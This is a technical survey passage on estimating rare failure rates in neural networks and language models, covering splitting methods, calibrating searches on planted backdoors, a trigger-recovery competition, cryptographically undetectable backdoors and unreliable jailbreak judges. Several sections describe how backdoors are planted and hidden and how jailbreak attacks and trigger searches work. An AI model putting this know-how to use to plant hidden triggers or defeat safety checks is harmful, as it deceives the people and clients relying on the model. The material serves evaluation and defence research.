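With n independent samples and a failure probability of p, the relative error is about 1/√(np), so matching a 12% error takes about 72 million samples. The gap widens quickly as failures become rarer. When the failure probability is one in a billion, splitting with the same population has an error of about 14%, and independent sampling would need 48 billion samples to match it.

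Removing more candidates at each cut uses fewer queries but increases the error. The table gives ideal figures for p = one in a million and N = 1,000, assuming one query per new candidate.

| Kept at each cut | Relative error | Queries | Independent samples for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but one | 12% | 14,800 | 72 million |
| Half | 14% | 10,500 | 50 million |
| A tenth | 23% | 5,500 | 19 million |

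Real searches need more queries, because one Metropolis–Hastings move rarely makes a copy independent of its parent and each move can take a query. If every replacement in the first row needs ten moves, the run takes about 139,000 queries. With 100 moves per replacement, it takes about 1.4 million, a fiftieth of what independent sampling needs. The two methods need the same number of queries at around 5,200 moves per replacement.

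An unbiased estimate can still be too low in most runs. With a population of ten instead of 1,000, half of all runs would return less than about half the true p, and a few large overestimates would raise the average to p. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, ran subset simulation 500 times on a textbook problem. The estimates were skewed, but their logarithms roughly followed a bell curve. A tester should therefore calculate the margin of error on the logarithm of the estimate. In the one-in-a-million example, where the error is 12%, the 95% interval runs from about 0.79 to 1.26 times the estimate.

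### When the inputs are random

Webb and colleagues brought splitting to neural networks to estimate the share of inputs that fail. They offered it as an alternative to formal verification, which tries to prove that no input in a given region causes a failure. Such proofs were impractical for large networks, and a single counterexample ends the attempt without showing how common failures are. For a photograph, the reference distribution could be uniform over all images within a fixed distance of it. The score is the largest amount by which a wrong class's output exceeds the right class's, so A starts at zero. They also describe a network that steers an unmanned aircraft to avoid colliding with another. Its inputs are the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft.

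All the randomness is in the inputs, and the method needs only ordinary runs of the network. Webb and colleagues report that it reproduced the results of formal verification on benchmark problems and worked on larger networks. If the method finds no failure, that is only statistical evidence that none exists.

Text is harder, because Metropolis–Hastings needs small, reversible moves. Wu and Hilton (2024) study a simplified version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The input is a random string of tokens, the model always outputs its most likely next token, and A is the set of inputs that make it output one particular token. For reference values, they ran small models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight distributions.

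They tested two kinds of estimator. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target token more common than it is under the reference distribution. Each input that produces the token is then weighted by how much less likely it was under the reference distribution. If it was 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a hit. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) uses *activations*, the numbers that a network computes internally. It splits each of n recorded activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder, which gives n² combinations.

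*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (July 2026), applies splitting to the same problem. The population is a set of last-layer activations, each a list of 512 numbers that the search can change by small amounts. The score is the target token's output value minus the highest output value of any other token. The reference distribution is heavy-tailed and fitted to activations from ordinary inputs, and the moves follow its gradient so that candidates stay close to typical activations.

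Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on models with one, two and four layers, using 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling often found no hits for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided estimates of zero but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting beat QLD on all three models when the methods were scored by squared error in the log probability. QLD did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates, because it tended to overestimate.

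The reference values limit the precision of this comparison. If a behaviour occurs once in a billion inputs, 4.3 billion inputs give only about four expected hits, with a relative error of 48%. The splitting method estimates the behaviour's probability under the fitted distribution of activations, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu traced several severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. All the models were tiny by current standards.

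*RareTrap* (Eshra and colleagues, September 2026) applies subset simulation to whole prompts. Its population consists of random vectors of 200 numbers, each of which is converted into a 40-token prompt. Mutation slightly changes the numbers, so the discrete text never has to change in small steps. The search first tries 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 of them fail. Otherwise it continues to 1,000 prompts, then uses 900 new queries after each cut.

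The system reached the target behaviour in all 40 tests on open models, and 16 of those tests needed only the first 200 prompts. Eshra and colleagues used prompts from the same distribution to test commercial models through an online service. GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting produced at least 20,000 tokens for about 1.3% of prompts, an estimate that took 1,900 queries. In nearly all these responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token budget, so the user would have received no text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 20,000 tokens with a probability of 0.034% at high reasoning effort, and 6,000 tokens with a probability of 0.023% at medium effort. Each Claude estimate took 3,700 queries.

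Splitting mattered much more for Claude than for GPT-5.4. With 1,900 independent prompts, a tester would expect about 25 failures from GPT-5.4, enough to estimate its failure rate with a relative error of 20%. With 3,700 prompts to Claude at medium effort, the tester would expect only 0.9 failures and have a 42% chance of seeing none. The commercial models sampled their responses at random, so these estimates reflect randomness in both the prompt and the response, whereas the results for open models depend only on the prompt.

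Eshra and colleagues checked the method by running it five times on each of four tests. On all four, the average result was within the 95% interval from independent sampling. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events, which they could not check this way.

The estimates depend strongly on which model's token embeddings turn the random numbers into text. The table shows the estimated probability that a response has at least 20,000 tokens, for prompts made with the tested model's own embeddings and for prompts made with those of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model.

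| Model tested | Its own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

For the first model, changing the prompts changed the estimated rate by a factor of 59. Using the same prompts for every model makes comparisons fairer, but the size of the difference between models can still depend on the prompts. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to fall into repetition on prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, but seven times as likely on prompts from another small model. Both results are valid because they apply to different prompt distributions.

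### When the outputs are random

Splitting is simpler when the prompt is fixed and p is the probability that one sampled response fails. A model writes a response one token at a time, so the search can copy a partial response and have the model sample a new continuation for each copy. These continuations follow the reference distribution, so the search needs no Metropolis–Hastings moves.

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that splitting gives an unbiased estimate for step-by-step processes like this one, whatever score guides it. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't shift its average.

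*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) uses weights instead of cuts. Suppose that 100 partial responses each start with a weight of 0.01, and that after a few tokens two of them look likely to turn toxic. The search puts those two in one group and the other 98 in another, then resamples each group to 50 members and divides the group's total weight equally among them. The promising responses now weigh 0.02/50 = 0.0004 each, and the others weigh 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If ten of the promising responses end up toxic and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a toxic response is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. Any way of forming the groups gives an unbiased estimate, because resampling preserves each group's total weight and the tokens always come from the original model.

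In one test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a children's story, and a classifier checked the continuation for toxicity. About a million independent samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. The table gives results from 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The gain is the number of independent samples needed to match the precision of one sample from the weighted method.

| How the search grouped partial stories | Runs that returned zero | Gain over independent sampling |
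|---|---|---|
| By the model's activations, then by toxicity | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| By toxicity only | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| At random | 91.2% | 0.18 |

The best version little more than doubled the value of each sample. Grouping by toxicity alone was worse than independent sampling, probably because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its first few words. The best version avoided estimates of zero, which independent sampling would return in about 84% of runs of this size, but its estimates still varied from run to run by more than their average. Liu and colleagues report that the best version's average estimate was within 4.2% of the reference value. However, that value comes from only about 13 toxic stories, so it is itself uncertain by about 28%.

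They also tested harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per run. For disinformation, the reference probability was 2.6%, and five runs gave an average estimate of 2.2% with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. Independent sampling would have given a standard deviation of about 0.50 points, so splitting had no visible advantage for such a common failure.

A clearer benefit appears when the definition of failure changes later. After searching for extremely toxic stories, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The best weighted estimate of the new probability was within 1.2% of the reference value. Two methods that had learned to generate extremely toxic stories underestimated this probability by about 60%, because they had rarely produced the milder ones.

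Good guidance can greatly increase the gain over independent sampling. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of hot, dry extremes in a climate model that generates weather by gradually removing noise from random data. The method steers samples towards the event and uses weights to correct the estimate. For events with probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, it was 9 to 1,413 times as fast as independent sampling. The score guiding the search was a measurable property of the weather, which may be a more reliable guide than the toxicity of a half-written story.

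### Forecasting from the largest values

Jones and colleagues measure elicitation probabilities for a limited set of prompts, fit a curve from extreme value theory to the largest ones, and use it to forecast the largest probability among many more prompts. This avoids having to sample the rarest cases. Randomness in the choice of prompts and in the responses to each prompt both matter here.

As a simplified example, suppose that the highest elicitation probability is one in 100,000 among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000. If every tenfold increase in the number of prompts keeps raising the maximum tenfold, the worst of a million prompts will have an elicitation probability of 10%. A tester could forecast this without finding any prompt close to that bad.

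The forecast depends on the trend continuing, whereas splitting sends queries to the rare cases themselves. Jones and colleagues also assume that the evaluation prompts resemble the ones users will send, and they suggest using past traffic or small trial releases to obtain such prompts. The forecast can't account for a few users who phrase requests in ways that never appear in the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment so that developers can correct the forecast as new prompts arrive.

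### How splitting estimates go wrong

The most serious error occurs when A consists of separate regions and the search reaches only some of them. Suppose A has two regions. The first contains nine inputs in a million, and the inputs around it score low. The second contains one input in a million, and scores rise steadily towards it. The true p is ten in a million. A population of 1,000 has only a 0.9% chance of starting with a member of the first region. Otherwise, the early cuts remove the inputs near that region, and small mutations can't move the survivors back to it. More than 99% of runs therefore return about one in a million, a tenth of the true value.

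The rare run that does start with such an input gives an estimate of about one in 1,000, because one candidate in 1,000 was already a failure. The estimate is close to correct when averaged over all runs, but someone who does only ten runs has a 91% chance of missing the larger region in all of them. The ten estimates would then agree closely, which would make them look accurate.

Breitung constructed counterexamples of this type for subset simulation. In one, the distance to failure shrinks slowly up to a certain point and then ten times as fast, so if another direction looks better at first, the samples follow it and move away from the most likely failure. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) still describe failure regions with several separate parts as a prominent challenge. In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) propose an extension for cases where the samples don't explore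 the whole space.

A tester can check for this problem by repeating the estimate with a different score. Changing the score doesn't change the correct p as long as A stays the same, so a clear disagreement means that the search missed something with at least one of the scores. The 2018 study of unbiasedness by Bréhier and colleagues tested several scores and found that, with too few runs, the confidence intervals sometimes did not overlap, even though every version was unbiased.

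Correlated copies cause a less dramatic error by making the estimate look far more precise than it is. If the search keeps a tenth of 1,000 candidates, refills the population with copies of them and rejects every mutation, the next population has only 100 different members. Two more such rounds leave ten, then one. The error formula still treats the population as 1,000 independent candidates. Warning signs are a low share of accepted mutations and a final population descended from only a few starting candidates.

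Tied scores can also distort the estimate. Suppose a search is meant to keep the top 100 of 1,000 candidates, but 150 score at or above the cutoff because of ties. If it keeps all 150 and still records a share of 10%, the estimate is a third too low. Webb and colleagues record the actual share, and Cérou and Guyader attach a random number to each candidate to break ties. Eshra and colleagues warn that RareTrap doesn't correct for ties, which can occur because different lists of numbers can produce the same prompt and different responses can have the same length. If all the candidates tie, a rule that removes every candidate with the lowest score removes them all, and the estimate becomes zero.

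If A is empty, adaptive splitting could continue forever, with each level closer to a boundary it can never reach. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and return zero. A zero estimate could mean that p is below the minimum or that the search got stuck.

A method can even return zero for a fairly common failure. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the reference probability of a harmful answer about illegal goods was one in 400. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a rival method that learns where to search, returned zero in all five runs, although 1,024 independent samples would contain two or three such answers on average. A zero from independent sampling sets an upper limit on p, as the next section explains, but a zero from splitting doesn't unless the tester has other evidence that the search could have reached A.

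## What a failed search shows, and how often searches miss

Splitting can return zero because it never reached the target set, and any other search can fail for the same reason. How much a tester can conclude from finding nothing depends on how they chose the inputs.

### No failures in n tries

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the reference distribution and none of them fails. If the base rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives

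p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 draws produce no failures, the base rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For a million draws, the bound is about 3 in a million. The 95% means that if the base rate were above 0.3%, a tester would get 1,000 draws without a failure less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound after n draws without a failure is about 4.6/n.

The bound applies only to the reference distribution and to failures the tester would recognise. If a judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n.

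An adaptive search that finds no failures doesn't give such a bound based on its whole budget. Suppose that 1% of the reference distribution fails, but the inputs around these failures have low scores. If a search starts with 100 random candidates, there is a 37% chance that none of them fails. Suppose that happens, and selection then moves the population to another part of the input space, where 9,900 more queries find nothing. A tester who treated all 10,000 queries as independent draws would put the base rate below 0.03%, but the true rate is 33 times that. The later candidates descend from the early ones, so thousands of queries may have tested the same small area. Only the first 100 candidates came from the reference distribution, and they bound the base rate at about 3%.

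A deceptive score or a target set with several separate regions can mislead a search in this way. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* showed in tests that importance sampling can also return zero for a token that does occur.

A failed search is evidence that the network doesn't have the failure being sought, if the method usually finds such failures when they exist. To weigh that evidence, the tester has to know how often the search misses them.

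### Calibrating a search on planted failures

One way to measure how often a search misses is to plant failures in a copy of the model, for example by training it to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears, and then run the search on the copy. Suppose the search finds the planted failure in 30% of runs. If the real model had a failure that was equally easy to find, the probability that ten runs would all miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%. A tester who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had such a failure would lower that estimate to 2.7% after ten failed runs.

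The 30% is an estimate. If it came from 6 successes in 20 runs, its 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. At 12%, ten runs would all fail 28% of the time, so ten failures would be weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

An average can also hide differences between failures. A search that finds every planted failure in 30% of runs has the same average as one that always finds three failures out of ten and never finds the other seven. Ten failed runs of the second search are no more informative than one, because repeating it never finds those seven. The probability of missing a failure chosen at random remains 70%, and the tester's estimate falls only from 50% to 41%. It is therefore better to run the search several times on each planted failure and report the results for each one separately.

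Even a careful calibration applies only to failures that are as easy to find as the planted ones. A tester can't directly check how easy an unknown failure is to find, but planting several kinds of failure shows how much the search's success rate varies.

### Attacks on problems with a known solution

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, investigated whether attacks on safety-trained chatbots failed because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. They used two white-box text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, neither of which is evolutionary. When ARCA could change 30 tokens after the user's question, it made GPT-2, an older model without safety training, produce a chosen toxic phrase in 84% of cases. It succeeded in 8% of cases on Vicuna, a safety-trained chatbot. GBDA succeeded in 16% of cases on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

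To test the attacks, Carlini and colleagues built problems that they knew had a solution. They took passages from Wikipedia, placed up to a million random token sequences in front of each, and recorded GPT-2's next token. They then used rare next tokens as targets. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but a rare context can produce a closing bracket instead. The problems had a base rate of one in a million, and the attack could change between 2 and 20 tokens, depending on the problem.

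ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. When Carlini and colleagues let the attacks change ten times as many tokens, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. Brute force solved all of them because the test included only problems it had already solved. Brute force was practical because GPT-2 is small and takes little compute to run. At this base rate, 3 million random sequences would give a 95% chance of solving any one problem, so a tester who can run that many queries has little reason to rely on either attack.

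At a success rate of 11.1%, one failed run hardly changes the odds that a similar failure exists, multiplying them by 0.89. The attacks' poor results on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that it was robust. Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept both images and text, including one built on Vicuna, by using gradients to adjust the image's pixels. These attacks succeeded every time. Other defences have also looked robust until someone tried a stronger search.

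### A competition to recover planted triggers

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five copies of Llama 2 7B. The organisers had poisoned the feedback used in safety training, so each copy answered harmful requests when a particular string followed them. Contestants had the models' weights and a separate model that scored how safe each answer was. For each copy, they had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible.

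Twelve teams entered. The table shows the total score over the five models, where lower means more harmful.

| Entry | How it searched | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| No added string | | 12.0 |
| Cod (third place) | Genetic algorithm with gradient steps | −20.4 |
| Krystof Mitka (second place) | Combining tokens that differed between the models | −29.7 |
| TML (first place) | Changing one token at a time and keeping improvements | −33.4 |
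| Planted triggers | | −37.7 |

Of 60 possible answers, one matched a planted trigger exactly and another missed only the final punctuation mark, both from Mitka. If a hit only has to move the score at least halfway from its value without a trigger to its value with the planted one, 27 of the 60 answers were hits. On the fourth model, two teams found strings that scored lower than the planted trigger, and TML's had no token in common with it. The target set therefore included inputs the organisers had not planted, and a search could find a serious failure without recovering the trigger.

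Cod's entry was the clearest example of evolutionary search. It kept the five best strings, split and recombined them, swapped their tokens, and used gradients to improve the results. The gradient steps produced the largest gains, so the entry doesn't show how well evolution alone would have done. It did well on four models, but on the fifth it lowered the score only from 1.8 to 0.3, while the planted trigger lowered it to −7.5.

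TML also used a simple form of evolutionary search, hill climbing with a single candidate. It worked because TML had first reduced the number of tokens to try. All five models came from the same base model, so TML looked for tokens whose internal representations differed most between them. For four of the models, this cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. The number of possible five-token strings fell from about 3 × 10^22 to less than a billion. Mitka used a similar comparison. Rando and colleagues point out that a tester would rarely have several such models to compare.

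The organisers gave some teams computing grants worth about 100 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip. Cod and Mitka both used these grants, but the contest set no common limit on computing. The teams also had help that a real tester would lack. The organisers told them that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong.

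### Other tests with planted behaviours

Later methods often find a trigger without evolutionary search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoning data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates text with 510 different sampling settings. It then collects strings that recur in the text, ranks them by how they affect the model's internal attention and output, and tests whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour.

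The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 21%. The 41 models also shared one trigger and one response, so the 88% detection rate is weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect other triggers. Two other scanners did worse on these models than in their original papers.

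*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central idea on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts generated by the poisoned model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Although the paper did not test the full scanner, its result suggests that a success rate measured on fixed strings may not carry over to triggers based on meaning or tone. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers of this kind, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Although they knew the planted behaviour, their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

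Longer triggers are also harder to find. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of possible triggers of k tokens at about 30,000^k, or 27 trillion for three tokens. They build the trigger up from promising single tokens, which takes much less computation than trying every combination but works only if part of the trigger already has some effect. In tests reported in *CSO-LLM* (2026), competing methods recovered a one-token trigger for some models and datasets but not for others, and they fell furthest behind the paper's own method on a three-token trigger.

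A search may not need to find the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model, while other models needed more of the trigger. The more easily part of a trigger sets off a backdoor, the more inputs will work, and the more often mutated copies of those inputs will work too.

How easily a search finds a behaviour also depends on how the behaviour was trained into the model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with planted behaviours and an AI agent that investigates them. The agent found behaviours more easily when the model had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. Further training to resist questioning made the behaviours even harder to find. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, so a tester should calibrate the whole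 procedure rather than its parts.

Planted behaviours sometimes fail to appear, which makes a search look worse than it is. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models with planted behaviours before using them. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to trigger prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, and the study's method worked on all seven. If it had failed on the other six, a tester who skipped the check would have reported a success rate of 54%. The check also removes weak behaviours, so the result applies to strong ones. Even for those, seven successes out of seven are consistent with a true rate as low as 65%.

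### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Some failures cannot be found by any practical search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove this for planted backdoors, under cryptographic assumptions. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications.

The company can hide a backdoor with a *digital signature*, which uses a secret key to produce a valid signature for any message and a public key that lets anyone check a signature but not create one. The company adds a part to the classifier that treats some minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, this part reverses the classifier's decision. The company can then sell applicants small changes that guarantee approval.

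The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, though much of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm without the secret key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with access to the weights. The result covers every evolutionary search that a tester could run in practice, whatever its score, population or mutation rule.

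On inputs without a valid signature, the altered classifier gives exactly the same answers as the original, so its answers can't guide the search. If a signature had 128 bits and only one value was valid, a random guess would succeed about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts. Starting the population with an input known to have a valid signature wouldn't help, because seeing valid signatures doesn't make it practical to forge one for a new message.

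Someone who reads the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures, since this construction does not hide it. A second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and training data, but it applies to a much simpler network, with one hidden layer of random weights and an output layer that is the only part trained. The company draws the random weights from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the classification. The proof depends on the assumption that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Unlike in the signature version, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the secret by subtracting one from the other.

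These results rule out a general test that could clear every model from an untrusted supplier. They concern backdoors that someone builds in a particular way, so they don't imply that ordinary failures are equally hard to find, or that any given model has such a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss protections that don't depend on finding the backdoor. A client could require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with honest random numbers, though this is harder when the client also relies on the supplier's expertise. The client could also add random noise to each input and average the classifier's answers, which blocks backdoors that need only small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change. Further training may not help, because the supplier can build the network so that ordinary gradient training leaves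 it unchanged.

Many backdoors in language models enter through poisoned training examples and can't have the same cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter training only through the labels that mark which examples contain the trigger. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from these examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender both reached accuracies of 85% to 94% on an easy trigger, and both stayed near 50% (chance) on a hard one.

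However, a defender whose search has found nothing has no triggered examples to learn from. Kaneko tested getting them by using a method called Piccolo to propose likely triggers and the poisoned model to label them. The backdoor required several strings to appear together. The defender could reconstruct the rule with at least 95% accuracy from at most 10,000 examples when it involved up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten.

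### When the hits are false

A search can also appear to succeed when it has only found the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured this with 6,642 human labels on responses that five attacks drew from four open models. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had already marked as harmful, and the study tested four other judges on the same responses. This excludes easy cases, so the judges would do better on ordinary responses. But a search selects responses in a similar way, because it keeps those its judge scores highly.

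On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench judge was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unaltered harmful requests and 58% accurate on a larger Gemma model's answers. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a randomly chosen harmful response from Llama above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. The 48% was for an attack that uses a judge's score to improve its prompts. Changing the score at which a response counts as harmful wouldn't fix this, because it doesn't change how the judge ranks responses.

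Even rare judging errors become a problem when a search makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and a model never gives a harmful answer. With one response per request, the attack appears to succeed 0.1% of the time. With 10,000 responses per request, the judge flags an average of ten, and the chance of at least one false hit is over 99.99%. Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request, made up to 10,000 attempts per request in this study. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the study corrected for false hits and the lowest afterwards.

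The correction multiplies an attack's success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. This estimate is reasonable when each request has one flagged response but can be too low when there are several. If precision is 20% and the judge's errors are independent, a request with five flagged responses has a 67% chance of having at least one that people would consider harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

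Adding judges helps less than expected because they make similar mistakes. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. In the earlier example where 91% of the final population were false hits, a second judge that made the same mistakes would leave most of them in.

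Mitra's check with a larger judge suggests that reliability also depends on the subject. The larger judge confirmed 18 of the smaller one's 21 harmful labels for cybercrime, but only 5 of 10 for copyright. The two agreed about refusals 96% of the time, but their agreement on whether a response was harmful was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both judges came from the Llama 3.1 family, so they may share errors that this check couldn't reveal.

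Judges can also miss real failures, which matters more when a search finds none. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language models as judges against 15 kinds of attack and found that the judges' reliability depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, some of those attacks could make judges label every harmful output as safe.

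The best remedy is to have people score random samples of the flagged and unflagged responses. Suppose a search tries 1,000 requests, with one response each, and the judge flags 400. If people confirm 40 out of 100 flagged responses, about 160 of the 400 are real failures. If they find no failures among 100 unflagged responses, then by the 3/n rule up to 3% of the unflagged responses, or 18 of the 600, could still be failures. A different judge can do some of the scoring more cheaply, but the tester should first compare it with human labels on responses from the same kind of search.

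### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a failed search only if the report gives its budget, the number of runs, and how they were scored. The budget should include queries to the model, calls to the judge and to any language model that writes the mutations, and the computation used to tune the settings. The number of runs should include those that found nothing. The report should also name the judge and define what counts as a failure. Mitra's Gemma study gives most of these details, including the total computing time (about 60 hours on GPUs) and the rule for each score, but it doesn't give a success rate on planted failures.

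Testers should measure the success rate on planted failures with the same budget and settings as the real search, and report it separately for each kind of failure. Suppose a search has failed ten times on a real model, and when run once on each of 60 planted failures, it found 18 (30%). The table shows why that average is not enough, assuming that failures of the same kind are equally hard to find.

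| Planted trigger | Found | Chance of ten failed runs if the real model had one |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 15 of 20 | About 1 in a million |
| Three words | 3 of 20 | 20% |
| A topic | 0 of 20 | At least 22%, and possibly 100% |

The ten failed runs are strong evidence against a one-word trigger, weak evidence against a three-word trigger, and possibly no evidence against a topic trigger. The lower limit for the topic trigger comes from the 95% bound on the success rate, given 0 successes in 20 attempts.

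The report should give the results of independent rescoring, including how many responses were checked and how the tester chose them. For a failed search, the most useful responses to check are those that came closest to counting as failures. If people read 200 near misses picked at random from a larger set and find no failures, up to 1.5% of that set could still be failures that the judge missed.
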